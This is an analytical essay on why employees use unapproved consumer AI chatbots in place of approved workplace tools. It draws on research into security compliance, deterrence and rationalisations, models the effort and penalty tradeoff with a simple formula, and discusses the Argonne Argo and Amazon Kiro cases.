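Most rule-breaking at work involves skipping a small chore rather than setting up a hidden system. In *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. Their decisions depended mainly on how much they thought compliance would burden or benefit them, and also on the burdens and benefits they saw for their employer. People put up with a limited amount of security effort, their "compliance budget", and comply less once they have used it up. Beautement and colleagues advise employers to use this budget where compliance matters most.

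In the lecture slides *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, Sasse says that the burden people perceive from security measures matters more than the burden an observer would measure, and that it builds up across tasks. This burden includes mental effort, delays and having to restart an interrupted task. The slides give examples of users who spent 30 minutes a day logging in and two hours a month updating passwords. *Comply or die is dead*, an analysis of 126 employees' reasons for breaking policy, also points to a perceived conflict between security and productive work.

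If the burden of security rules adds up, an approved AI tool may fail because of rules unrelated to AI. Suppose that staff at two firms will tolerate 15 minutes of security chores a day. Existing rules take up five minutes at one firm and 13 at the other. Both introduce the same approved chatbot, whose logins and warnings take four minutes a day longer than a public chatbot's. The total rises to nine minutes at the first firm, where staff comply, and to 17 at the second, where they start skipping some of the chores. They might go back to the public chatbot, or they might use the approved one and stop encrypting their files, in which case the rollout would look like a success while security got worse elsewhere. The second firm could win users for its chatbot by abolishing a pointless password rule.

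The idea's weak point is that nobody can tell in advance how large the budget is. After any lapse, a researcher can say the budget had run out, and 17 interviews are too few to show where the limit usually lies. The idea is more useful as a reason to add up all the demands on staff than as a way to predict who will switch tools.

### Shadow security

Staff who give up on an official rule often still try to protect the data. Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014) named this behaviour in *Learning from “Shadow Security”*, which analysed 118 interviews with employees of one multinational in the United States and Britain. The company advertised the study in its staff newsletter, its head of information security promised not to follow up on individuals, and each participant received the equivalent of $40. Interviewers asked about the company's security policies in general and did not press anyone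 to admit breaking them.

All 118 participants knew that the information they handled was important, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it. Yet 53 had found security mechanisms blocking their work, and 43 had used unofficial methods in response. One had learned to ask outside partners to rename a file so that it would get through the company's filter. Slow IT support had driven 38 to find their own solutions, and 13 mentioned staff using colleagues' logins because getting access took so long. In one case, access took about four months, and the new team member was about to leave by then.

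A participant without an encrypted USB stick described copying files to an ordinary one and deleting them afterwards. This was shadow security because the participant broke the encryption rule but added a precaution of their own. The precaution does little if the stick is lost before the files are deleted, and deleted files can often be recovered. Kirlappos and colleagues warn that such measures create a false sense of security, because employees protect against the risks they understand.

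Managers also helped spread unofficial practices. In the interviews, 57 participants said they worked out with their manager or colleagues what security messages meant, but the three managers in the sample had received no security training. Some staff who reported problems felt that nobody listened. Kirlappos and colleagues therefore recommend treating workarounds as information about which official measures don't fit the work.

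The counts come from volunteers at one company, so they aren't estimates for office workers in general. Many of the counts are probably too low even for the people interviewed, because the interviewers didn't ask everyone about every workaround.

### What carries over to chatbots

The causes found in earlier research on shadow IT also appear with AI. Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026), in *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, interviewed 32 managers and specialists at 27 Australian organisations that run communications, energy and water services. At 26 of the 27, interviewees described shadow AI as common. They blamed pressure to save time, slow approval and official tools that were late or limited. Many of the organisations had introduced approved tools, mostly Microsoft Copilot, but interviewees said these hadn't fully replaced shadow use. The interviewees were mainly senior people, who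 know much more about why approval took so long than about what their staff do, often out of sight, so their estimates of how many people use shadow AI are weak evidence.

Ease of access matters more now than it did in the older research. An employee who wanted a shadow database had to know how to build one or pay a consultant. A chatbot needs no installation and takes instructions in ordinary language. As one of the Australian interviewees said, "Everybody has Gemini on their phone". User skill, which 17% of the older publications listed as an enabler, is hardly a constraint any more.

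Slow IT departments also do more damage. Some of the Australian organisations plan their spending in cycles of four or five years, while an employee can open a chatbot account in a minute. By the time one organisation had written its rules, people were already using ChatGPT, and they carried on out of habit. Getting people to switch to an approved tool is harder than getting them to start with it.

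The compliance budget also applies more strongly to AI tools, because breaking the rules now takes so little effort. One participant in the shadow security study carried two laptops because neither allowed all the necessary work. Carrying both was a nuisance, and a slightly better official laptop would have been a relief. With an approved chatbot, the alternative is usually a phone the employee already carries, so even a small annoyance in the approved tool can be enough to send people back to their phones.

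Shadow security becomes less reliable with chatbots. A careful employee might delete the client's name from a contract before pasting it into a personal account, much as the participant with the USB stick deleted the files afterwards. But the price, the dates and the description of the goods may still identify the client. An employee with a shadow spreadsheet could often keep the data on a company computer, whereas every prompt to an outside chatbot sends data out, so the employee has to judge each one correctly. Even without an attachment, a lawyer who asks how to defend a takeover in a particular small industry reveals something about the client's business.

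This also makes discovery less valuable. When the bank's IT department took over the market data system, it controlled the system from then on. An employer that discovers a personal chatbot account can stop future leaks, but it can't bring back the documents staff have already sent. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues heard of staff putting engineering drawings, regulatory submissions and code containing personal information into public tools. Interviewees mostly considered the harm small, and the study found no major incident.

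The findings on why employers dropped shadow systems apply poorly to consumer chatbots. Employers dropped systems that were deteriorating, because a platform had aged, a supplier had failed or relying on the one person who understood the database had become a risk. Consumer chatbots rarely deteriorate this way, because large companies maintain them and release better models every few months. An employer that waits for the unofficial tool to become a nuisance may therefore wait a long time.

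Chatbots, however, lack much of what made the large systems hard to replace. Fürstenau and colleagues describe a file-sharing service that an employer managed to replace centrally despite its many users, because it was technically simple and few work routines depended on it. A chatbot used for drafting emails is similar, since nobody has to migrate a database and an employee can move to the approved tool in an afternoon. They can also move back just as quickly, which was not true of the recycling firm's truck computers.

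Officially adopting an AI product doesn't remove the unofficial version either. Buying managed ChatGPT accounts is similar to an IT department adopting a shadow system that works well, since staff keep the product they like. But the bank had only one market data system to adopt, whereas personal ChatGPT accounts still exist after a company buys managed ones, and staff can keep using both.

Chatbots also serve far more tasks than a typical shadow system did. A successor to the truck computers would have had to plan routes, while an approved chatbot has to compete on drafting, research, coding and whatever else staff have discovered. Staff may prefer it for only some of these tasks, so mixed use is more likely than it was with most older systems. The four outcomes describe mixed use badly because they assign one fate to a whole system. An employer might do better to ask which tasks have moved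 to the approved tool.

The most popular explanation for shadow IT, that staff turn to outside tools because the official ones are poor, looks less simple for AI. Liu, Shan and colleagues surveyed 340 full-time employees for *Corporate AI Inadequacy and Employee Shadow Generative AI Usage* (2026). Employees who had inadequate company AI tended to be more frustrated but less afraid of falling behind in adopting AI, and the two emotions had different implications for shadow use. If that fear also pushes people towards outside tools, a company that introduces good AI may ease their frustration but give them another reason to use those tools. The survey can't establish cause and effect.

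The distinction between covert and open use is still helpful, but it has become harder to apply. Some Australian interviewees described staff using approved software, and data they were allowed to see, in ways that nobody had assessed. Suppliers had switched on AI features in products the organisations already owned. In these cases nobody was hiding a new system, but the IT department did not know in detail what was happening.

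Employees may also hide that they use AI at all, not just hide a tool from the IT department. In a 2024 survey by Microsoft and LinkedIn that Canale and Soulis cite, 52% of people who used AI at work were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks. These people have a reason to avoid even an excellent managed account, because an administrator may be able to see what they do with it. The older remedy of bringing a system into the open works only if users don't mind others seeing that they use it.

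Perozzo, Ravarini and colleagues (2025), in *From Shadows to Syntax*, argue that shadow generative AI grew out of shadow IT but adds new risks, including the erosion of knowledge within the organisation. They base this on an analysis of how the research literature developed, so it is better evidence of researchers' concerns than of what has happened in companies. The concern about lost knowledge is still reasonable. Colleagues could usually see from a shadow spreadsheet how an employee had reached a figure, even if the formula was wrong, but they may have no way to reconstruct the reasoning behind text pasted from a chatbot.

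Some of the older problems return when staff use agents instead of chatbots. A script that an agent wrote for one employee can break or become outdated, and when that employee leaves there may be nobody who understands it, as with the planning database at the IT services firm. The Australian interviewees reported no covert agents in early 2026, but a few knew of staff who had built their own systems for searching company documents with a language model. One organisation learned about such systems only when the staff who built them wanted to share them with colleagues.

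## How workers weigh convenience, rules and risk

An employee with a company chatbot in one browser tab and a personal one in another can choose between them for each task. A simple numerical model illustrates what influences that choice. Its numbers are invented, and people rarely make the calculation consciously, but it gives a rough idea of which changes by an employer would matter and how much.

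### A model of the choice

A tool's gain is the time it saves on a task, and its effort is the time and trouble of reaching it. An employee picks the unapproved tool when

(gain − effort) for the unapproved tool − (gain − effort) for the approved tool > p × F

Here p is the employee's estimate of the chance that the employer catches them on that occasion, and F is their estimate of how much getting caught would harm them. The right-hand side comes from deterrence theory, which assumes that people weigh how likely a punishment is and how severe it would be.

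Suppose an employee has to summarise a long report. The consumer tool saves 30 minutes. The approved tool saves 20 but takes three minutes longer to reach, so it saves 17 overall, 13 fewer than the consumer tool. If the employee would give up a 40-hour week (2,400 minutes) to avoid getting caught using the consumer tool, they will be deterred only if the chance of getting caught is above 13/2,400, or about 0.54%, per use.

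A person who uses an unapproved tool on each of 230 working days would have to expect more than one reprimand a year for the risk to deter them. If the employer catches them only once in ten years, the chance of being caught is one in 2,300 per use, and the penalty would have to feel as bad as losing 12 weeks of work.

Mixed use follows as soon as the difference varies from task to task. In this example the chance of getting caught is 0.2% per use, which makes the expected penalty 4.8 minutes:

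| Task | Consumer tool saves (minutes) | Approved tool saves, less 3 minutes' effort | Difference | Employee's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a figure in company files | 0 | 12 | −12 | Approved |
| Rewording an email | 4 | 1 | 3 | Approved |
| Repairing a spreadsheet formula | 12 | 7 | 5 | Consumer |
| Summarising a long report | 30 | 17 | 13 | Consumer |

The same person would use both tools in one afternoon without being inconsistent. If the employer removed the three extra minutes of effort, the worker would switch to the approved tool for the formula but not for the report. To get the worker to switch for the report too, the employer would have to provide a better tool or more than double the expected penalty.

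The formula leaves out the employer's losses. Suppose one in 10,000 such uses leads to a leak that does the company damage equivalent to 500,000 minutes of staff time. The expected loss is then 50 minutes per use, nearly four times what the employee gains, but the employee doesn't bear it. Emmanuelle Vaast, a management professor at McGill University, points out in Canadian HR Reporter's *Why do employees keep turning to shadow AI?* (2026) that one person's faster AI-assisted work can also mean more checking for colleagues.

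Real employees are less selfish than this. In the shadow security study, most interviewees took active steps to protect company data. *Effects of Task Type and Organization Identification on Shadow AI Usage* (Huang, 2026) argues that people often use shadow AI for their employer's benefit, and proposes an experiment to test this. But an employee who wants to help the company may count the hours saved, which are easy to see, and overlook the small chance of a leak.

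### Approval, log-ins and caps

Effort required only once, unlike a log-in at every use, matters less the more someone uses the tool. The North Carolina transport department required staff to complete one to two hours of online training before it gave them access to Microsoft's Copilot, according to *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026). At 17 minutes saved per task, an employee would recover that time in four to eight tasks. The training, which covered data privacy, is a small demand on a regular user, but someone who is just curious may not complete it when a public chatbot requires none.

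Slow approval is worse than a slow log-in because, until the employer approves a tool, employees can only choose between the consumer tool and no AI at all. In the example, the consumer tool's advantage rises from 13 minutes to 30, so only a chance above 1.25% deters the employee. A monthly usage cap has the same effect once the employee reaches it. Someone who has used only the approved tool for three weeks may then open a personal account to meet a deadline, and will have access to both tools afterwards.

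For their bachelor's thesis, *AI in the Shadows*, Bergh, Hörnfeldt and Schnitzer (2026) interviewed 14 people at seven organisations in Sweden that use Copilot. One interviewee said that an organisation that is too slow ends up with widespread shadow IT. He thought his own employer's open approach had kept shadow AI down, but added that in a year he might have to admit he was wrong. Most of the interviewees run or advise on AI policy, so this is informed opinion about what other staff do.

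A second Swedish organisation lets staff try new tools and seeks an official agreement with the supplier when one becomes popular. It doesn't pursue the few developers who use their own tools, but they have to pay for their own licences and usage. The interviewee expected this to become painful enough to bring them back to the approved tools. An employer can make unapproved tools harder to use in this way without having to detect who uses them.

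A poll by Ricoh, which sells office technology, had similar results. According to Canadian HR Reporter, 45% of workers said they used unapproved AI tools at least monthly to get work done quickly, and 53% blamed extra work and friction in the approved tools. The 53% presumably covers only people who use unapproved tools. Blaming the approved tools also makes breaking a rule look more reasonable, so the figure probably overstates how many workers would switch if those tools were easier to use.

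Effort and gain also differ between people who have the same tools. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) reports interviews with software professionals who are blind or have low vision. By default, GitHub's coding assistant beeped whenever it made a suggestion, then interrupted the screen reader to read the suggestion aloud, so several participants ignored the version built into their code editor and used a web page instead. If an employer approves only the built-in version, a blind engineer has to put in far more effort than a sighted colleague.

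The gain was also larger for them. AI described diagrams and screenshots they would otherwise have had to ask a sighted colleague about, and one participant said the job took "so much longer" without it. After weighing the help against the risk to their job, some secretly used AI where their employer banned it, sometimes on a personal laptop. In the model, a penalty that deters most staff may not deter those who need the tool most.

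### Habit and saved history

People who already use a chatbot at home have learned how to phrase requests to it, and it may hold months of their conversations and instructions. Switching takes time up front, while a better tool saves only a little time on each task. Suppose the approved tool saves two minutes per task but takes 90 minutes to set up the way the employee likes. At one task a day, the employee needs nine working weeks to make up the setup time. An employee who cares mainly about getting through this week will keep using the chatbot they already have.

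The role of habit deserves stronger evidence than it has. Bergh and colleagues list habit, and the blurry line between private and professional use, among the drivers of shadow AI. Interviewees in the Australian infrastructure study also mentioned habit, but in both studies interviewees were mostly explaining other people's behaviour. Comparing new recruits who had never used a chatbot with those who had could separate habit from preference, but none of these studies did so.

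A bad first experience can also stop people from trying a tool again, even after it improves. One blind developer in *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* had given up on an inaccessible product and had no interest in checking whether the company had fixed it. If staff generally behave this way, and an employer rushes out a poor assistant and improves it six months later, few of them may try it again. Delaying the release has a drawback too, because staff spend those months getting used to something else.

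### Monitoring and hidden use

Monitoring raises the chance of catching violations, but it can also make the approved tool less attractive to people who would rather hide their AI use from an administrator. Canale and Soulis report that in the 47-country survey by Gillespie and colleagues, 61% had avoided revealing when they used AI, and 44% admitted using it in ways that broke company policy. If both figures describe the same group, at least 17% hid their AI use without admitting to any violation. These people may worry about looking lazy or replaceable, since fear of punishment for breaking the rules is an unlikely reason for them to hide it.

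Suppose new monitoring raises the expected penalty for using a personal account by the equivalent of six minutes. It also makes the employee uneasy about the managed account, which deters them as much as losing ten minutes per task would. The employee now has more reason to use the personal account. Because the penalty applies mainly on the work laptop, the obvious way to avoid it is to use a phone, and personal account use will then appear to fall in the employer's traffic data.

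Some people have good reasons for wanting privacy. One blind professional had clients who didn't know he was blind, and he didn't want them to find out. Another had lost contracts within days of mentioning his disability, and had AI reformat his code so that nothing in it would reveal he was disabled. A log of requests to describe screenshots could reveal what they were hiding. An employer can ease this concern by keeping prompts out of performance reviews and letting security staff open them only after an alert, provided that workers trust it to follow these rules.

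Hiding AI use may also harm workers' performance, as *When Hiding Hurts* argues. The paper introduces a measure of employees' "stealth use" of generative AI, developed with samples in Britain and China. One plausible reason for the harm is that people who hide their methods can't ask a colleague to check them. Secret use may therefore help workers less than they think.

### Unclear rules and tolerant managers

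Employees who don't know whether a use breaks a rule have little reason to fear a penalty. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026) covers eleven teams in a software organisation, where some staff were unsure whether policy let them use sensitive work information with AI tools. The interview notes don't establish whether such a policy existed. Participants also asked for tools suitable for sensitive information, which suggests that at least some would have used an approved tool if they had known of one.

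Workers who know their employer's rules on AI also seem to know more about the risks. For *Chat First, Worry Later* (2026), Nirschl, Glas and colleagues surveyed 224 people in Europe who used ChatGPT for work. Those whose employers had policies on generative AI knew more about how ChatGPT stores and processes data, though knowledge was low overall. They also used it for a wider range of tasks. Where there was no policy, people relied on their own judgement, and those with stronger privacy concerns used ChatGPT less often and for fewer tasks.

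Nirschl and colleagues found no sign that the type of policy affected how people used ChatGPT. Restrictions may still work, since the sample included only people who used ChatGPT for work and so left out anyone a ban had stopped completely. The answers also date from about five months after ChatGPT Enterprise came out, when few workers had an approved version to switch to.

Managers can make a rule ineffective without changing it. If a supervisor praises a fast report and never asks how the employee wrote it, the employee has less to fear from using an unapproved tool and more to gain. Managers also set an example through the tools they use themselves. TrustedTech's *Bosses Using Banned AI Are the Biggest Threat to Workplace Data Security* reports a poll of 2,001 British and American employees in March 2026, in which 65% of senior decision-makers used unapproved AI tools, compared with 31%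 of the staff they manage. TrustedTech is a vendor, and senior people may feel safer admitting such use. The poll also covers only what managers do themselves, so it is weak evidence about what they let others do.

The interviews contain more direct evidence of tolerance. A senior colleague of one of the blind professionals knowingly ignored forbidden AI use. An interviewee at one of the Swedish organisations told Bergh and colleagues that eliminating shadow AI wasn't the goal, because some of it helps innovation. That may be a sensible trade-off for harmless experiments, but staff can't easily tell whether the same tolerance extends to entering a customer list into an unapproved tool.

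### Penalties and excuses

Studies of security rules mostly find that fear of punishment predicts rule-breaking less well than people's justifications for it. In *Neutralization*, Siponen and Vance (2010) asked respondents to read short stories about someone who breaks a security policy. In one, a manager copies the customer database to an unencrypted USB drive to work while travelling, although he knows the company recently reprimanded someone for doing this. Respondents estimated how likely they were to do the same, and rated statements about penalties, shame and six types of excuse, which criminologists call neutralisation techniques because they let people break a rule without feeling guilty.

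| What respondents rated | Correlation with intention to break the rule |
|---|---|
| It is all right if it gets the job done | 0.66 |
| It is all right under a deadline or with little other choice | 0.57 |
| My good work or general obedience makes up for it | 0.55 |
| It is all right if nobody comes to harm | 0.53 |
| It is less wrong if the rule is unreasonable or takes too long to follow | 0.45 |
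| It is all right if I don't know or understand the rule | 0.34 |
| Shame | −0.26 |
| Formal penalties | −0.28 |
| Lost respect or promotion prospects | −0.30 |

A correlation of 1 means that two answers rise together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The top excuse has a far stronger correlation than any penalty, but part of its lead may come from the wording. Someone who would copy the database to save the company time will naturally agree that it's all right to break a policy to get a job done, so the two answers are close to being the same opinion. People may also come up with the excuse after they decide, rather than decide because of it.

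The excuses also fit the model better than they first appear to. Getting the job done is the gain, and following a slow rule is effort. The model leaves out conscience, which can be added to the right-hand side as a moral burden that the employee feels whether or not anybody catches them. If that burden is equivalent to 15 minutes, the employee in the first example would never use the consumer tool for the report, since it is only 13 minutes better. If the thought that "it's for the company" cuts the burden to five minutes, adding the expected penalty of 4.8 minutes brings the total to just under ten, and the employee uses the tool.

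A later study, *Effects of Sanctions, Moral Beliefs, and Neutralization on Information Security Policy Violations* (Vance, Siponen and Straub, 2020), supports adding this term. It surveyed 615 employees of one multinational across 48 countries and multiplied each person's estimate of how likely a penalty was by its severity, much like p × F. Neither formal penalties nor the disapproval of others significantly predicted intentions to violate policy. Moral belief had the largest effect (−0.47 on a standardised scale), followed by excuses (0.20) and shame (−0.12).

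Penalties could still work even if fear of them seems unrelated to behaviour. Suppose the unapproved tool's advantage is worth 13 minutes to staff, and they consider the expected penalty equivalent to losing between one and five minutes. Even the most fearful would still choose the unapproved tool, so fear and behaviour would look unrelated. A survey like this can show that the penalties people currently expect make little difference, but it can't show what a much larger penalty would do.

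Trinkle, Warkentin and colleagues (2021), in *High-Risk Deviant Decisions*, studied much larger sanctions by asking future auditors about falsifying records of a security problem, which could cost an auditor their licence. These sanctions did reduce intentions to break the rules. In the model, a penalty worth five years' work would deter the employee with the report even if the chance of getting caught were only one in 40,000. But falsifying an audit is fraud, and few employers would end a career over a pasted report. If staff don't expect their employer to carry out a threat, it adds little to F.

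Even the future auditors could excuse themselves by saying that a supervisor had pressured them. Tolerant managers therefore both reduce the penalty and supply the excuse. In a survey of 246 British employees about removable devices and unsafe links, *The Nexus Between Sanctions and Neutralization in Information Security* (2025) found that strict sanctions can offset the effect of excuses.

Nearly all of this research measures what people say they would do. *A new perspective on neutralization and deterrence* (2017) is an exception, and it deals directly with shadow IT. It surveyed employees of four organisations and found that those who excused violations on the grounds that their good work made up for them were more likely both to intend to use shadow IT and to actually use it. If that carries over to AI, the people most likely to use unapproved tools may include valued, hard-working staff,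 whom managers are least inclined to punish.

The closest test with an AI tool involved students. Goyal, Chauhan and Motiwalla (2026), in *Examining business students’ intentions to misuse ChatGPT*, surveyed 413 business students in India who had already used ChatGPT for assignments. Every type of excuse was associated with a stronger intention to misuse it, and excuses mattered more than deterrents overall. Severe formal penalties, moral beliefs and the certainty of feeling ashamed were associated with weaker intentions. Employees can probably find excuses more easily than students, because an employee using a personal chatbot is usually doing work the employer wants, while a student who cheats gains an unearned grade.

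### Training against excuses

If excuses help people break rules, an employer might try rebutting those excuses. Siponen, Puhakainen and Vance (2020), in *Can Individuals' Neutralization Techniques Be Overcome?*, tested this at an energy company's office in the United Arab Emirates, where staff were choosing weak passwords. Of the 98 employees, 87 attended a 90-minute training session, where they learned the password policy and a memory trick for making strong passwords. For 66 of them, the trainer also went through the common excuses one by one and explained why they don't justify a weak password. The other 21 were the comparison group.

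Staff who heard the counter-arguments became less willing to use the excuses and more willing to use strong passwords, and the effect was still there three weeks later. But the experiment had weaknesses. Staff chose sessions that suited their schedules, so they weren't randomly assigned to groups, although the groups gave similar answers beforehand. One of the researchers led the training, and staff reported on their own behaviour. After an hour and a half of hearing why weak passwords are inexcusable, they may have given the answers they thought were expected.

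Part of the training also reduced effort. Staff had thought that strong passwords were hard to remember, and the trainer used the memory trick to show the experimental group that this excuse was wrong. The equivalent for AI would be to sit down with staff and do one of their usual tasks in the approved tool. This could counter the excuse that the tool takes too long, but if the tool really is slow, it would show staff that they were right to avoid it.

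### Is it just ignorance?

A simpler explanation for shadow AI is that people don't know the rules, so they don't weigh the penalty for something they believe is allowed. Older research on shadow IT offers some support. One study found that most people who violated IT standards didn't know they were doing so. In the Emirates office, most staff knew a password policy existed but couldn't recall what was in it. The doubts in the software organisation suggest that the rules for AI are no clearer.

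Other findings count against ignorance as the main cause. The PagerDuty survey probably overstates how many people knowingly use forbidden tools, but those who do aren't acting out of ignorance. In Siponen and Vance's study, not knowing the rule was the excuse most weakly related to intention. Vance and colleagues tested knowledge more directly by adding a sentence to some scenarios, chosen at random, saying that the character realised the act broke company policy. The added sentence made no significant difference to whether respondents would do the same.

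That last result is weaker evidence than it looks. The scenarios described violations of the respondents' own company policy, such as sharing a password, and many respondents probably already knew these were violations. Employees have had far less time to learn the rules for chatbots. They may know that their company has an AI policy without knowing whether it covers pasting a document with the names removed into a free account.

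Employees can also find it convenient not to know the rule. Looking up the policy takes ten minutes and might rule out the tool they want to use, while not looking it up leaves them with an excuse. Employees who avoid the policy for this reason are still making the kind of choice in the model. Ignorance probably explains why many people first use an unapproved tool, and convenience why they continue after somebody has told them the rule.

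An employer can test how much of its staff's personal-account use comes from not knowing the rules. It could use the same kind of staggered rollout that would test a new assistant, sending some teams a one-page list of which tools they may use with which documents, and sending it to the rest two months later. If personal-account use falls sharply in the first teams during those two months, ignorance was much of the problem and the list has fixed that part. If use barely changes, the employer will have to change the tools, the effort they take to use or the penalties.

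## The capability gap between approved and consumer tools

An employer that wants to improve its approved tool first has to find out what the tool lacks. In the invented example of summarising a long report, most of the consumer tool's advantage came from greater capability rather than easier access. This capability gap can come from the model, which produces the text, or from the harness, the software that gives the model files, tools, memory and instructions.

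### What approved tools lack

In-house assistants often run on an older or smaller model, because it costs less or because nobody has tested the new one yet. Employers that host an open-weight model on their own machines also use a model that trails the best commercial ones. Staff may not notice the difference when they reword an email, but these models make more mistakes on a difficult spreadsheet or a long piece of code.

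A model can also process only a limited amount of text at once. Developers measure this limit in tokens, fragments that average about three quarters of an English word. A 200-page contract with 400 words per page has 80,000 words, or about 107,000 tokens. If the approved tool accepts 32,000 tokens, the employee has to split the contract into four parts. The model then can't process pages 12 and 180 together, so it can't detect a contradiction between them.

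Many in-house assistants get around the limit by searching for relevant passages first. *TVS Sidekick* (Reyero Lobo, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) describes one at the British arm of TVS Supply Chain Solutions, a logistics company. Sidekick searches the company's documents and passes the ten passages closest in meaning to the question to a language model, which writes the answer. This suits a question about the returns procedure, but would probably fail for a question about how many of 60 customer contracts allow late delivery, because the model would receive passages from ten contracts at most.

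Other gaps come from missing features. An assistant without web search can't look up a regulation that changed last week. Without file upload, staff have to copy text by hand, which often loses tables and images.

Employers may also add filters that block prompts containing personal data or forbidden topics. If a filter blocks 2% of harmless prompts, somebody who sends 20 of them a day will run into it every two or three days. People in human resources, who handle personal data all day, will run into it far more often. Employers limit usage mostly to control costs. Many consumer subscriptions charge a flat monthly fee, whereas an employer that pays per token pays more when staff use the tool more.

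Some of these restrictions protect data. A web search can send words from a confidential document to another company, and a filter sometimes stops a real leak. Other restrictions add no protection, such as keeping an old model when the supplier's contract covers the new one on the same terms. An employer can therefore go through the missing features one by one and ask which leak or error, if any, each omission prevents.

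The approved tool can also be the more capable one. Reyero Lobo and colleagues analysed interviews with 24 members of the company's IT department, and 16 valued Sidekick for finding things in company documents, which a public chatbot can't access. Thirteen said it gave too little technical detail, especially developers working in an old programming language with little documentation. A consumer chatbot would have even less information about the company's internal programs, so this weakness gives staff no reason to switch to one.

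Sidekick was good at working with company data, but staff did not use it heavily. They sent it more than 500 prompts in March and April 2025 and more than 250 in May and June. The interviews took place in March and April, so some of the earlier prompts may have come from people trying Sidekick out for the interviews.

### How reviews make the approved tool old

Before staff get a new AI tool, lawyers negotiate what the supplier may do with the data, security specialists test where the data goes, a manager finds the money, and the IT department connects the tool to the company's login system. Each team has other work, and one often can't start until another finishes. Amazon took about six months to assess OpenAI's coding agent Codex and then told its staff not to use it, according to Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025).

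A slow review may uncover a serious fault, and other customers may find one in the meantime. But the model ages during the review and after approval. Suppose a review takes six months and the employer replaces its model once a year. The model is six months old when staff first get it and 18 months old just before it is replaced, so on average they work with a year-old model. Halving the review to three months would lower the average to nine months. Keeping the six-month review but replacing the model every three months would lower it to seven and a half.

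The same delay does more damage when AI models improve quickly. To illustrate this with the earlier numerical model of an employee's choice, suppose the approved tool is always six months behind an otherwise identical consumer tool and takes three minutes longer to reach. As before, the employee expects a penalty worth 4.8 minutes for using the consumer tool.

| Extra minutes the consumer tool saves per task with each month of progress | Gap after six months' delay | Gap plus three minutes' effort | Employee's choice | Longest delay before the employee switches |
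|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 4.5 | Approved | 7.2 months |
| 0.5 | 3 | 6 | Consumer | 3.6 months |
| 1 | 6 | 9 | Consumer | 1.8 months |

An employer with a six-month review keeps this employee on the approved tool when AI progress is slow but loses them to a consumer tool when the pace doubles, even though the review hasn't changed. If progress becomes four times as fast, the employer has to cut the delay to a quarter to keep the same people on the approved tool.

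The problem is smaller for easy tasks than the table suggests. Once a model can reword emails well enough, a newer one saves no more time, so a six-month delay makes no difference. Fast progress widens the gap mostly on hard tasks, such as fixing a large program. Staff may then use the approved tool for routine work and consumer tools for the tasks where they most want help, which can also involve the most sensitive material.

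Employers can shorten the delay by approving a platform that offers several companies' models instead of a single product. When the platform adds a new model, most of the lawyers' and security specialists' earlier work still applies. Somebody still has to test the new model, because it may make different mistakes, and a new agent may take actions that the old one never attempted.

### Argo at Argonne National Laboratory

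One of the few studies with both usage records and interviews comes from Argonne, a US national laboratory with several thousand employees. In January 2024, the laboratory gave them all access to Argo, an in-house chatbot that ran on a private copy of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. No system inside or outside the laboratory stored the conversations. Staff logged in with their laboratory accounts and also had to use the laboratory's VPN when off site.

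Wagman, Dearing and Chetty (2025), in *Generative AI Uses and Risks for Knowledge Workers in a Science Organization*, analysed the first eight months of Argo's usage records. Fewer than 10% of staff used Argo in each month. The number of monthly users grew by 174% between February, the second month, and August, the last, which implies that fewer than 4% of staff used it in February.

They also surveyed 66 employees between April and June 2024. 82% had used ChatGPT and 67% had used Argo, the approved tool. Seven had used no language model at all, so at least 39 of the 44 who had tried Argo had also tried ChatGPT.

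The 15-point difference is weak evidence that staff preferred ChatGPT. Wagman and colleagues asked which models staff had ever used, at work or at home, and ChatGPT had been available for over a year longer than Argo. They also recruited respondents through mailing lists and presentations, and people interested in AI were more likely to answer. Two thirds of respondents had tried Argo, while fewer than a tenth of all staff used it in a given month, though some respondents had probably tried it once and stopped.

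The 22 interviews give better evidence of a capability gap. A safety manager said that what the laboratory could host was "just so much more limited" and that the appeal of outside tools was obvious. A manager of scientists preferred ChatGPT but had so far used it only with data that raised no security concerns. If that is accurate, this manager's use of ChatGPT did little harm, but avoiding harm depended on judging every document correctly.

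The laboratory launched Argo with GPT-3.5 ten months after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. By August 2024 the laboratory was 17 months behind. Using the older model did not improve privacy, which came from running a private copy, and the laboratory later added GPT-4 Turbo to the same service. But for much of the study, the gap was smaller than these dates suggest, because the free version of ChatGPT also ran on GPT-3.5 until May 2024. Until then, only staff who paid for ChatGPT got a better model by leaving Argo.

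Argo's privacy appealed to several interviewees, who trusted it more than commercial chatbots. In the survey, 12 respondents wrote that they had no privacy worries as long as they used tools the laboratory had declared secure. Only three wrote that they considered the laboratory's tools safer but preferred the features of commercial ones, though others may have felt the same without mentioning it, since the questions were open-ended.

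Many of the other 90% of staff probably made little use of any chatbot in 2024, including ChatGPT. Even among the respondents, who were fairly keen, only 29% agreed that language models had become essential to their work, and 44% raised doubts about the reliability of such models in general. For employees who rarely used chatbots, a better approved model would have raised adoption without displacing a consumer tool.

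There is little later information about Argo. Argonne National Laboratory's *How generative artificial intelligence is changing work at a national laboratory* reports that almost 1,600 employees had attended the laboratory's training sessions on generative AI. In August 2025 the software company Ask Sage (2025) announced that the laboratory had adopted its platform, with more than 25 models, as its "preferred, lab-wide AI solution". The company said the laboratory had moved from its own chatbot to get broader capabilities. But Argo was still running that October, when Argonne National Laboratory (2025) advertised a talk about it and promised statistics showing "growing adoption". The speaker was Matthew Dearing, who co-wrote the study and whose team develops Argo. The company and the laboratory both have reasons to describe their tools favorably, and neither announcement includes the share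 of staff who use either tool.

### Amazon steers its engineers to Kiro

At Amazon, the in-house tool and its main rival used models from the same company. Amazon released Kiro, its own AI coding tool, in July 2025. In October it told staff not to use Codex. It then briefly gave the same instruction about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but withdrew it when a reporter asked. In November two senior vice presidents, Peter DeSantis and Dave Treadwell, sent staff a memo naming Kiro as the recommended AI coding tool. Amazon would keep supporting the outside tools already in use but did not plan to add more.

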